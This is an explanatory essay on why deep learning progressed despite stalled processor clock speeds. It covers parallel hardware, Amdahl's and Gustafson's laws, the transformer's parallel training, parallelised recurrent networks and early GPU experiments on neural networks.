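# Serial speed and parallelism in deep learning: what its progress depends on and what hardware trends imply

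## What is the difference between a faster processor and a more parallel one?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit a large body of examples. This takes an enormous number of operations, almost all of them multiplications and additions, so progress in the field has depended heavily on progress in computers.

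A computer can do more arithmetic in a given time by doing each operation faster (serial speed) or by doing many operations at once (parallel throughput). Until the mid-2000s, engineers improved both. Serial speed then largely stopped improving, as the clock rates of ordinary processors levelled off at a few gigahertz. Yet the computing used to train neural networks has grown by several times a year. This can sound like a contradiction because people use "faster computers" to mean both serial speed and parallel throughput.

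### Steps in order and steps at once

Serial computation consists of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. An example is squaring a number, adding one, keeping the last fifty digits, and repeating this a million times. Round 1,000 needs the output of round 999, so adding a second computer wouldn't make it faster. Parallel computation consists of operations that can happen at the same time because none needs another's result. For example, when a photograph is brightened, each pixel can be changed independently, so a million processors could brighten a million pixels at once.

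Some tasks can be done either serially or in parallel. Adding up a million numbers with a running total takes 999,999 additions in a row. Enough helpers working at the same time can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. They do the same number of additions but finish in 20 rounds.

Latency is the time one operation, or one chain of operations, takes from start to finish, and throughput is the amount of work finished per second, however many operations run at once. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis's standard textbook *Computer Architecture*, compares how the two have improved. An Intel processor from 1982 took 320 nanoseconds to complete a simple operation and could complete at most 2 million instructions a second. An eight-core Intel chip from 2021 took 5 nanoseconds and could complete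 at most 89,600 million instructions a second. Latency therefore improved 64-fold, and peak throughput about 45,000-fold. Between the chapter's 2010 and 2021 chips, latency rose from 4 nanoseconds to 5, while peak throughput rose by almost 80%.

A chip's clock is a regular pulse that keeps its circuits in step, and the clock rate is the number of cycles it completes each second, in hertz. At 3 gigahertz (3 billion cycles a second), light travels about 10 centimetres in one cycle. Clock rate is the most visible part of serial speed, but not the only one. The time a program takes is the number of instructions in it, times the cycles each instruction needs, times the length of a cycle. Designers can therefore speed up a program at the same clock rate by overlapping neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other. Engineers call this instruction-level parallelism. The chip finds it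 automatically, and the programmer still sees a single sequence of steps.

For neural networks, the usual unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second, so it measures only throughput. A machine with one arithmetic unit that does a billion operations a second and a machine with a thousand units that each do a million both deliver a billion FLOP/s. They take the same time to process the photograph, but the first machine finishes the chain of squarings a thousand times sooner.

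### One fast stream of instructions, or many slower ones

Nearly every computer in use descends from a design that John von Neumann described in 1945. In a von Neumann, or stored-program, machine, the memory holds both the program and the data. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out, and moves on to the next. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server, and its designers devote much of the chip's area to running this loop quickly. They add caches, which are small, fast memories close to the arithmetic circuits, and circuits that predict which way a program will branch so that the processor can start early on the instructions that follow.

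A GPU (graphics processing unit) began as a chip for drawing images, where the same calculation applies to every point on the screen. Because GPUs look so different from CPUs, it is tempting to describe deep learning's rise as an escape from von Neumann's architecture. That is a misleading way to put it. Hennessy and Patterson, in the sixth edition of *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, group GPUs with machines that have a single instruction stream and multiple data streams, a category that Flynn introduced in 1966. In such a machine each processor has its own data, while one control unit fetches instructions from one instruction memory and sends them to all the processors. The program still sits in memory, and hardware still fetches it piece by piece. What changes is how much arithmetic each fetched instruction sets off. (A modern GPU contains many such groups, each working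 through its own instructions.)

Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), in service since 2015, takes parallelism further. Its first version had a grid of 256 by 256 units that each multiply and add, so it could do 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle. GPUs and TPUs are both accelerators, chips built to do many arithmetic operations at once.

Part of this arrangement's advantage is that it saves energy. Hennessy and colleagues report that, in one recent manufacturing process, fetching a 32-bit number from main memory takes nearly 200,000 times as much energy as adding two 8-bit integers. A specialised chip that fetches less and does its arithmetic on shorter numbers can use the energy it saves to run far more arithmetic units. But the chip is less general, and a program made of unpredictable decisions, each of which depends on the one before, would leave most of those units idle.

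### Why clocks stopped

In 1971 Intel released the first single-chip processor, the 4004. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018), it had about 2,300 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), ran at 740 kilohertz and drew around half a watt. By 2003, after seventeen years in which clock rates rose by almost 40% a year, the fastest chip in the record compiled by Hennessy and colleagues ran at 3.2 gigahertz. The chip they list for 2022 also runs at 3.2 gigahertz, whereas it would run at about 1,900 gigahertz if the earlier growth had continued.

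The obstacle was heat. A chip's dynamic power, the power it spends on switching, is

P = C·V²·f

where C is the capacitance (roughly, how much charge each switching event has to move), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Raising f raises power in proportion. But a higher clock usually needs a higher voltage as well, so that the transistors switch in time, and voltage enters the formula squared. Hennessy and colleagues work the example downwards: cut voltage and frequency by 15% each, and power falls to 0.85³, or about 61% of what it was. One can extend their example. Two cores at the reduced setting draw about 1.23 times the power of the original core and do 1.7 times the work, provided the work splits in two. That bargain is the case for parallel hardware in miniature, and the proviso is the case against it.

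For thirty years, two trends meant that chipmakers did not have to choose between speed and parallelism. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, which he put at every year in 1965 and revised to every two years in 1975. Dennard scaling is the IBM engineer Robert Dennard's 1974 observation that as transistors shrink, the power used per unit of chip area can stay constant.

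Suppose a new generation of chips shrinks every length by a factor of 0.7. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values, and the clock can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about 0.49, of its former value, and so does the area of each transistor. The same piece of silicon therefore holds twice as many transistors, each switching about 40% faster, and gives off no more heat than before. Chips that scaled this way sped up existing programs without anyone rewriting them.

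It ended because voltage stopped falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and if designers set that threshold too low, current leaks through even when the transistor is off. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes two physical limits: voltage is hard to reduce much below 1 volt, and an insulating layer in each transistor leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick. With voltage fixed, the sum above gives a power per transistor of 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1, in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. To hold it steady with all the transistors switching, designers would have had to slow the clock by 30% each time.

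Chips were already close to the limit of what a fan can cool. Hennessy and colleagues report that the Intel 80386 of the 1980s used about 2 watts, while a recent server processor uses 270 watts on a chip about 2.5 centimetres on a side. Some newer chips approach 1,000 watts, but they need liquid cooling. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also identified power as the main reason clock rates had stalled, and raised the possibility that they would even fall.

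Accounts differ on when clock rates plateaued. Hennessy and colleagues say clock rates flattened from 2003 and Dennard scaling ended around 2004. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* puts the plateau in 2005, and Shape of Code puts it in 2007. The slowdown took several years, and the argument here doesn't depend on the exact date.

Transistor counts kept rising regardless. The milestone chips listed by Hennessy and colleagues include a Pentium 4 from 2001 with 42 million transistors and a Core i7 from 2010 with 1.17 billion. The Apple M2 of 2022 has 20 billion, about a fifth of what Moore's two-year doubling would have given, so this trend has slowed too. According to the Simons Foundation, engineers used the extra transistors to do more per tick of the clock, to speed up access to memory, and eventually to put several complete processors, now called cores, on one chip. Intel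 cancelled its high-performance single-processor projects in 2004 and joined the rest of the industry in building multicore chips. The programmer Herb Sutter responded with an article whose title, *The Free Lunch Is Over*, became the standard name for the change. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) recounts Sutter's warning that concurrent programs would keep speeding up, while programs with only one thread, or sequence of instructions, would fall behind.

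### How slow is slow?

The best-known figures for the slowdown come from successive editions of the Hennessy and Patterson textbook. The figures are based on SPEC, a suite of ordinary programs that computer makers run to compare processors. The seventh edition gives these rates.

| Period | Growth in performance per year | Growth in clock rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | about 25% | under 15% |
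| 1986–2003 | about 52% | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | about 23% | close to zero |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | close to zero |
| 2015 onwards | about 9% | close to zero |

Faster clocks account for only part of the 52% performance growth. Performance grew faster than clock rate throughout those years, which Hennessy and colleagues attribute to instruction-level parallelism and caches.

The latest figures in the table are harder to interpret. In the sixth edition, Hennessy and Patterson estimated that performance was doubling only every 20 years, or about 3.5% a year. Patterson wrote in 2018, in the abstract of a conference talk published by O'Reilly, that microprocessors had improved by 3% in the previous year. The newer edition replaces the 3.5% with 9%, but Hennessy and colleagues warn against reading this simply as a recovery in serial speed. The fastest scores since 2007 come from runs in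 which software automatically spread the program over several cores, so some of the 9% is parallelism. Modern chips can also switch off idle cores and run one core faster for a short time. This "turbo" clock reached 5.1 gigahertz in 2022, though it had risen by only about 2% a year since 2011.

Other estimates from the early multicore years were also low. Preshing reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19% a year and then found it was closer to 5%, and that a graph from Chuck Moore of AMD showed single-threaded performance declining. The true rate for a single thread is probably between 3% and 9% a year. That range is precise enough here, because ten years at 52% multiplies performance by 66, while ten years at 9% multiplies it by 2.4, and at 3% by 1.3.

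### What more processors can buy

If cores are what the industry can supply, the next thing to know is how much a program gains from having more of them. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the pessimistic answer in 1967. Let s be the share of a job's running time, on one processor, that must happen in order. With N processors the rest shrinks to (1 − s)/N of the original time and the serial part stays as it was, so

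speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

A job that takes 100 hours on one processor might include 5 hours of serial work. With 100 processors, the other 95 hours shrink to 57 minutes, so the job takes just under 6 hours and the speed-up is about 17. With 10,000 processors, it takes a little over 5 hours, so the extra 9,900 processors save less than an hour. The serial work still takes 5 hours however many processors are added, so the speed-up can never exceed 20.

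John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people seldom use large machines this way. Someone who gets a hundred times the hardware usually wants to run a bigger job in the same time, rather than finish the old one sooner. If the run still takes 100 hours on 100 processors, and the serial part still takes 5 hours, the remaining 95 hours hold 9,500 processor-hours of parallel work. A single processor would need 9,505 hours for this larger job, so the speed-up is about 95. The serial share of the work has dropped from 5% to about 0.05%, which raises the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's formula from 20 to about 1,900. In general, if s' is the share of time the parallel machine spends on serial work, Gustafson's speed-up on N processors is N − s'(N − 1).

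The two laws are consistent, since putting the serial share of the larger job into Amdahl's formula gives Gustafson's answer. Amdahl holds the job fixed, while Gustafson holds the time fixed. Gustafson's optimism is therefore justified only if the serial part does not grow along with the job and a larger job is worth doing.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Farsight's *The End of Moore's Law*, a magazine article for general readers, makes the usual point that threads often have to wait for each other's results, so doubling the cores does not double a computer's useful capacity. It makes an exception for graphics, but only until a screen has all the resolution anyone needs, after which more parallel hardware gains nothing. That argument is reasonable for screens, but it fails for any task that is as parallel as graphics and where larger jobs continue to bring more benefit.

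### Do stalled processors mean stalled AI?

The state of hardware has made many people pessimistic about AI. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* lays out the premises: better chips have driven the improvement in AI for years, and Moore's law, depending on the measure, has either stalled or soon will. Eric Holloway went further in a 2019 argument relayed by Slashdot's *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?* He held that AI owed its power more to Moore's law than to AI technology itself, so AI's expansion would quickly halt when Moore's law ended. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lays out and rejects the same reasoning that if devices stall, nobody will be able to scale AI much further.

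Arguments of this kind tend to confuse two different slowdowns. Clock rates stopped rising in the mid-2000s, whereas transistor counts are still rising, though their growth has slowed more recently. Crawshaw (2016), in *Limits of Superintelligence*, expected the end of Moore's law to slow AI significantly, on the premise that machine intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors or, more accurately, of switching events. On that premise, the clock plateau does not in itself slow AI, because a billion switching events count the same whether one fast circuit produces them in sequence or many slow ones produce them together. To conclude that stalled clocks will stall AI, one must also assume that a good part of the work AI requires has to happen in order.

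The opposing view is that only the total amount of arithmetic matters, not the order in which it is done. An early version appears in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which proposed estimating the brain's computing capacity in operations per second and then extrapolating computer power until the two meet. Farsight notes that Ray Kurzweil restated Moore's law as calculations per second for a given sum of money. This measure also ignores whether the calculations come from one processor or a thousand.

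The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and Bostrom mentioned a project that hoped to get 10 trillion from a hundred thousand volunteers' home computers. The volunteers' computers would do far more arithmetic in total, but Bostrom recognized the difficulty, adding that the approach works best for tasks that are easy to do in parallel. The whole disagreement is about whether training a network is such a task. If training is like brightening the photograph, the volunteers' arithmetic is as good as the supercomputer's, ignoring the time needed to move data between their computers, but if it is like the chain of squarings, most of that arithmetic is useless.

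In a 2018 abstract published by O'Reilly, Patterson reported a 3% gain in microprocessor performance and said that leading machine-learning researchers were increasing the computation they used for training tenfold each year. Faster execution of a single stream of instructions could not account for that increase. Most of it had to come from doing more arithmetic at once or running for longer, and doing more at once helps only if a neural network's arithmetic can be split up.

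## Why can a neural network be trained in parallel?

A neural network's arithmetic is easy to split up because nearly all of it is matrix multiplication. A network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, which form a grid, or matrix. No output depends on another in the same layer, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could compute all 4,096 at once.

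Training also sends many examples through the same weights. For a language model, the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. If 4,096 tokens form the rows of a second matrix, sending them all through the layer means multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

### Work and depth

The result has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, each a sum of 4,096 products, so the multiplication takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiply-adds. In computer science, a computation's work is its total number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous one's result. None of the 69 billion multiplications needs the result of another, so all of them could happen in one step. Adding up the 4,096 products in each entry then takes 12 rounds of adding in pairs, because 4,096 is 2¹². The depth is therefore only 13 steps.

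No chip has 69 billion multipliers. The first TPU, with its 65,536 multiply-add units, would need about a million cycles for this job, and a chip with twice as many units could finish in about half the time if its memory could supply data fast enough. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU divides the work. The GPU cuts the result into tiles and assigns each tile to a different processor, which can finish it without exchanging data with the others. Each number in the two matrices is used in 4,096 multiplications, so the chip can do a lot of arithmetic for each slow fetch from memory.

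The forward pass runs the examples through the layers and measures how wrong the network's outputs were. The backward pass then calculates how that error would change if each weight changed slightly. This takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size at each layer. One gives the effect of the layer's weights on the error, and the other gives the effect of its inputs, which is used to do the same calculation for the layer before it. Each weight therefore takes part in about three multiply-adds, or 6 FLOP, for every token in training.

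### What stays in order

Some of the computation still has to happen in order. A layer needs the output of the layer before it, and the backward pass starts from the error, which doesn't exist until the forward pass has finished. After the backward pass, the training program adjusts all the weights a little, which completes one gradient step. The next step has to start from the adjusted weights.

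*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 32 layers and 6.89 billion weights. Each gradient step used 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the work of one step is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Each layer of this kind of model does about six matrix multiplications in a row, with some short sums in between, so 150 dependent operations per layer is a generous allowance. The depth of one step, going through all 32 layers and back, is then less than 10,000 operations. Dividing the work by the depth shows that, on average, more than ten trillion operations could happen at the same time.

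This run's 33,000 gradient steps come one after another, but the longest chain of sequential operations in the entire run is only about 300 million long, out of nearly 6 × 10²¹ operations in total. How much of this parallelism a group of chips can use also depends on how quickly they exchange data. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) object in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that research on larger models usually reports computation as a single FLOP count, which doesn't distinguish serial operations from parallel ones. This simplification does little harm for training, because the longest chain is so short compared with the total.

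### One token at a time, or all at once

The chain is short partly because researchers chose a design that makes it short. Until about 2017, most networks that processed language were recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. An RNN reads a text in order and keeps a list of numbers, its state, as a running summary. In the simplest version the state after token t is

h_t = tanh(W·h_{t−1} + x_t)

where x_t represents the new token, W is a matrix of weights, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The widely used LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) and GRU (gated recurrent unit, 2014) add gates that control how much of the old state survives each update, but they have the same dependence. State 1,000 needs state 999, just as in the chain of squarings.

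With a state of 4,096 numbers, each update takes about 15 dependent operations, so a passage of 2,048 tokens takes about 30,000 in a single layer. The updates are also poorly suited to a GPU. Mishra and colleagues explain that each update's output tiles are inputs to the next update, but they sit on different processors from the ones that need them. The chip therefore has to write the tiles to its main memory and read them back at every token.

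Programmers could partly remedy this by processing many passages side by side. *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (Martin and Cundy, 2017) explains that this turns each update into a multiplication of two matrices, which uses the chip better, but that the memory required grows with the number of passages and each gradient step takes longer. The program can also compute the new tokens' contributions for the whole text in one large multiplication, but the part that involves the old state still takes one small multiplication per token, in order.

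In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) gave this problem as one of the main reasons for designing the transformer. They wrote that the "inherently sequential nature" of recurrent models "precludes parallelization within training examples". They also noted that limited memory restricts processing examples side by side when texts are long, which is when it would matter most.

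The transformer replaces the running summary with an operation called attention. Each token gets three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network multiplies its query with the key of every token it may use, which gives a score for each. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values weighted by those shares. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

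attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. Within a layer, no token's result depends on another token's result, so the network can update the whole text together. Word order enters through extra numbers, added to each token, that mark its position.

Training can process all the positions in a passage in parallel because the text already exists. The network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and a mask sets the attention weights on all later tokens to zero so that the network can't use the answer. A passage of 2,048 tokens then gives 2,048 predictions to learn from in one pass. When a finished model writes new text, it has to generate the tokens one at a time because each prediction depends on the tokens before it.

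Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by total work, the minimum number of sequential operations, and the longest path a signal must travel between two positions in the text. Path length matters because networks learn a connection between distant words more easily when fewer steps separate them. Here n is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens a convolutional layer combines at a time. The entries show how each quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

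| Layer type | Work | Sequential operations | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²·d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n·d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k·n·d² | constant | log_k(n) |
| Self-attention limited to r neighbours | r·n·d | constant | n/r |

("Constant" here counts a matrix multiplication as one operation. Counted as in the 13-step example, the depth of attention grows with the logarithm of n, which is still very slow.)

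Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work, as the work column shows. With d at 4,096, attention over 2,048 tokens takes about half as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer, but over 100,000 tokens it takes about 24 times as much. On long texts, the transformer does more arithmetic in total so that less of it has to be done in sequence. This is worthwhile on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units, but not on a chip with a single fast unit.

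On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger of the two transformers scored more than 2 points above the best previous system, including combinations of several models. Its training took three and a half days on eight GPUs, with 300,000 gradient steps of one second each. The smaller transformer scored 27.3, against 24.6 for Google's earlier recurrent system, with about a seventh of the estimated training computation.

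### Did the transformer win because it suits the hardware?

These results don't rule out the possibility that the transformer was no better as an algorithm and simply ran well on the chips available at the time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the idea that a research idea "wins the hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

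Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but decades passed before the field widely accepted deep networks. She blames the CPU, which handled one instruction at a time and had limited memory bandwidth, so it was poor at large matrix multiplications. Engineers did build parallel machines in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine of 1985, but they designed most of them for the logic-based AI of the time, and there was no consumer market to pay for better ones. GPUs had such a market in video games and film. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s, which their designers hadn't planned for.

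Recurrent networks could be a later case of the same thing. Gonzalez (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, describes them as losers of the hardware lottery, since a long chain of small calculations leaves most of a modern GPU's roughly 10,000 cores idle. Hardware seems to have influenced the transformer's design too. Vaswani and colleagues considered two methods for scoring queries against keys, both needing a similar amount of work in theory, and used the one that runs on highly optimised matrix-multiplication code.

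Hooker's larger worry is that specialised chips make unconventional ideas harder to try. She cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard on capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images. These networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for standard matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) likewise warns that chips built around the transformer could hold back rivals such as diffusion models, which generate text by refining a whole passage over several rounds.

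Hooker concedes, though, that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also direct the design of hardware. Google built its TPU for neural networks that already worked. The word "lottery" also overstates the role of luck. Gamers happened to pay for the first suitable chips, but once heat had stopped clock rates from rising, only parallel hardware could still improve quickly, so an algorithm that depended on serial speed would have fallen behind even without video games.

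Comparing the designs by the arithmetic they need gives better evidence, because it removes the transformer's advantage in keeping a GPU busy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as many FLOP as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as many to reach a better level. So the transformer didn't win only because it suits the hardware, and its lead grows with scale. Short paths between distant words are one plausible reason. But the comparison doesn't correct for the years researchers have spent refining transformers, partly because they train quickly, while few people put the same effort into LSTMs. A fairer test would use recurrent networks that can also be trained in parallel.

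### Recurrence without the wait

One class of recurrent networks can be trained in parallel with a method that is older than the networks, now known as the parallel scan. Gonzalez traces it to the ILLIAC IV, an early parallel computer designed for 256 processors, which prompted Harold Stone to publish the method in 1973 as a way to solve certain chains of equations in parallel.

Suppose the state is a single number h, and each token multiplies it by one number and adds another. If the first token doubles the state and adds 1, and the second triples it and adds 2, together they turn h into 3(2h + 1) + 2, which is 6h + 5. A processor can work this out without knowing h, so one processor can combine tokens 1 and 2 while another combines tokens 3 and 4, and so on. This halves the number of updates, and the processors can then combine the results in pairs again. For 2,048 tokens, 11 rounds give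 the final state, and a similar number of rounds in the other direction gives all the states between. The computation then takes about 22 sequential steps instead of 2,048, but requires some extra arithmetic.

It works because two updates of the form "multiply and add" always combine into a third update of the same form. This fails if each update includes a tanh, because a thousand such updates combine into a thousand nested functions that have no shorter form. In 1975 Hyafil and Kung, also with the ILLIAC in mind, showed that linear recurrences gain from parallel processors, while a broad class of nonlinear ones in general does not.

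Martin and Cundy applied the scan to training recurrent networks in 2017. With p processors and T tokens, the time grows as T/p + log p instead of T. But when the state is a list of n numbers, the multiplier in each update is an n by n matrix. Combining two updates then requires multiplying two matrices, which takes about n³ operations, compared with n² for an ordinary update. For a large state, this cancels the gain. They therefore used only diagonal matrices, so that each number in the state has its own multiplier and doesn't mix with the others.

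On sequences of 65,536 steps, a parallel program ran the recurrence up to about 40 times faster than a serial version on the same GPU. Training complete networks sped up less, by 1.4 to 9.2 times, because the recurrence was only part of the work, as Amdahl's law predicts. On sequences of 16 steps, the parallel program ran the recurrence at about a twentieth of the serial speed, because coordinating the processors took longer than the calculation.

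A purely linear network would be too simple to be useful, but designers can put the nonlinear functions between layers instead of between tokens. The number of consecutive nonlinear steps then depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. State-space models, a family of networks built on linear recurrences, work this way. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) describes an early version that relies on the scan, and Mamba (2023) became the best known. Its successor Mamba2 is one of several designs that can instead cut the text into chunks and use ordinary matrix multiplication inside each chunk, which suits the GPU even better.

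The restriction to linear updates has a cost. Danieli and colleagues tested single layers on parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd number of ones. An RNN can solve it by flipping one bit of its state at each one. The Mamba2 layer got 51% right and the transformer layer 53%, about what guessing would achieve, while two nonlinear recurrent layers got 100%. (The limits of networks with a fixed number of layers are a topic of their own.)

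### Guessing every state at once

The nonlinear layers in that test came from a method that gets around the 1975 obstacle, at least for well-behaved networks. Danieli and colleagues use Newton's method, a centuries-old way to solve an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. Each round replaces the curve with the straight line that touches it at the current guess, then solves the equation for that line. To find the square root of 2 from a guess of 1.5, it gives 1.4167 and then 1.414216, which is correct to five decimal places.

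For an RNN, the unknowns are all the states in the text, and each token has one equation, which requires its state to follow from the previous one. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Make a rough guess at every state simultaneously, by treating each token as if nothing had come before it.
2. For each token, compute how far the current guess is from satisfying the equation, and how much the state would move if the previous state moved slightly.
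3. Use these to find a correction for every state. Because step 2 replaced the curved functions with straight lines, the corrections follow a linear recurrence, and a parallel scan can solve it.
4. Add the corrections and repeat from step 2.

In the worst case this takes as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it slower than reading the text in order. In the networks that Danieli and colleagues tested, three rounds were enough, both before and after training. A text of 2,048 tokens then needs three scans of about 11 levels each. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan. They report speed-ups of up to 665 times over a plain sequential version, but that is a weak baseline, because nobody would train a large RNN that way today.

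Large matrices are a problem for this method, as they are for the linear scan. For a state of 4,096 numbers, step 2 would produce 34 billion numbers for every 2,048-token text. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by redesigning the GRU and LSTM with diagonal matrices. The numbers in the state then don't mix during the recurrence, but other layers mix them afterwards. The researchers trained the resulting ParaGRU and ParaLSTM at four sizes, alongside a transformer and Mamba2, on the same data. The table gives each model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token (lower is better).

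| Weights | Transformer | ParaGRU | ParaLSTM | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.56 | 18.40 | 16.49 |
| 1 billion | 12.90 | 13.20 | 13.11 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.92 | 10.87 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.19 | 9.16 | 8.62 |

The recurrent models did worse than the transformer at smaller sizes but better at 2.9 billion weights, and the linear Mamba2 did better than both at every size. On question-answering tests, the 7-billion-weight recurrent models did better than the transformer on some and worse on others. The transformer was also the fastest to train. At the largest size, a gradient step took about 18% longer with ParaGRU and 38% longer with ParaLSTM than with the transformer.

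This is the closest thing so far to the experiment that Hooker thought so difficult, and it suggests that recurrence itself doesn't cause the LSTM's 29-fold disadvantage. The test isn't clean, because the recurrent models took their overall structure from the transformer and other parts from Mamba that the transformer in the comparison didn't have. Those Mamba parts may explain some of the result. The models were also small by current standards and trained on short passages, where the quadratic growth in attention's computation has little effect. The experiment does show that models with nonlinear recurrence can train at a practical speed on parallel hardware.

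Mishra and colleagues doubt that Newton's method is the right approach. They object that diagonal matrices sacrifice much of a nonlinear RNN's power, and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need. They argue that RNNs have done poorly on language mainly because their states were too small, so they enlarge the state from a list to a matrix, which also makes each update better suited to the GPU's multiplication units. They then run the recurrence in order and limit the slowdown by using very little of it. Replacing a single layer of an existing model with their recurrent layer improved accuracy about as much as using it throughout the recurrent part of the model, and barely slowed training. The small slowdown is expected from Amdahl's formula, since one slow layer among many is a small serial share of the work.

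Others are trying to shorten the chain while keeping the nonlinear recurrence. *ParaTTT* (2026) uses repeated guessing for a network whose state is a small neural network that keeps learning as it processes text. With two rounds of guessing, a model with 340 million weights trained 4.9 times faster than an earlier design of the same type. Two rounds give only an approximation, and the largest model had 1.3 billion weights. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) changes the recurrence to merge neighbouring pieces of text in a tree, so the chain grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It did well on artificial languages, but its experiments don't cover ordinary text.

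Gonzalez's dissertation explains when guessing all the states can work. The recurrence is stable if a small error in one state fades over the following tokens. A wrong guess near the beginning then has little effect on later states, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If small errors grow, as they do in a chaotic system, a late state can't become correct until nearly all the earlier ones have, and the method saves no time. A network's designer can choose a stable recurrence, as Danieli and colleagues did by limiting the size of the weights on the old state, but someone who wants to predict a particular chaotic system doesn't have that choice.

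## What is the evidence that parallel hardware made networks more capable?

Parallel chips suit neural network training, but they may not be why networks became more capable, because researchers also invented better methods and collected far more data over the same years. The cleanest test would be to run an old method on much faster hardware and change nothing else. Several groups did something close to this between 2009 and 2013.

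### Old methods on new chips

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They listed published examples with between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Larger networks could take weeks to train on a CPU, and the researchers noted that clock speeds had begun to hit a power limit, so waiting for a faster CPU was no longer a solution.

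They timed the training on a dual-core 3.16-gigahertz CPU, then on the same computer with an Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores. For a layer with 45 million weights, a million examples took nearly 35 hours on the CPU and 29 minutes on the card, which was 73 times faster. For a layer with about 600,000 weights, the card was only 13 times faster, because small matrices involve too little arithmetic to keep all its cores busy. Weight updates still happened in order, and the card split up the arithmetic within each one. The experiment measured only speed, not whether the larger networks were better at anything.

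Cireşan, Meier and colleagues did test this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), using the same model of card. Their benchmark was MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Most of the leading methods on it had become quite elaborate, but the researchers went back to plain networks, training five of them with ordinary backpropagation (the forward and backward passes described earlier). The card ran this 40 times faster than a CPU. Their program also stretched and rotated the training images slightly each time it used them, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

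| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test images wrong. The previous record was 39, and a plain network from 2003 with a single hidden layer had got 70 wrong. The improvement on the record could easily be luck, unlike the improvement on the 2003 network. At a fortieth of the speed, the best run would have taken about six months. Backpropagation was decades old and the image distortions dated from 2003, so the main change was the hardware. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their last network gives a small reason not to take that too far, because it trained for almost as long as the best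 one and made a quarter more errors.

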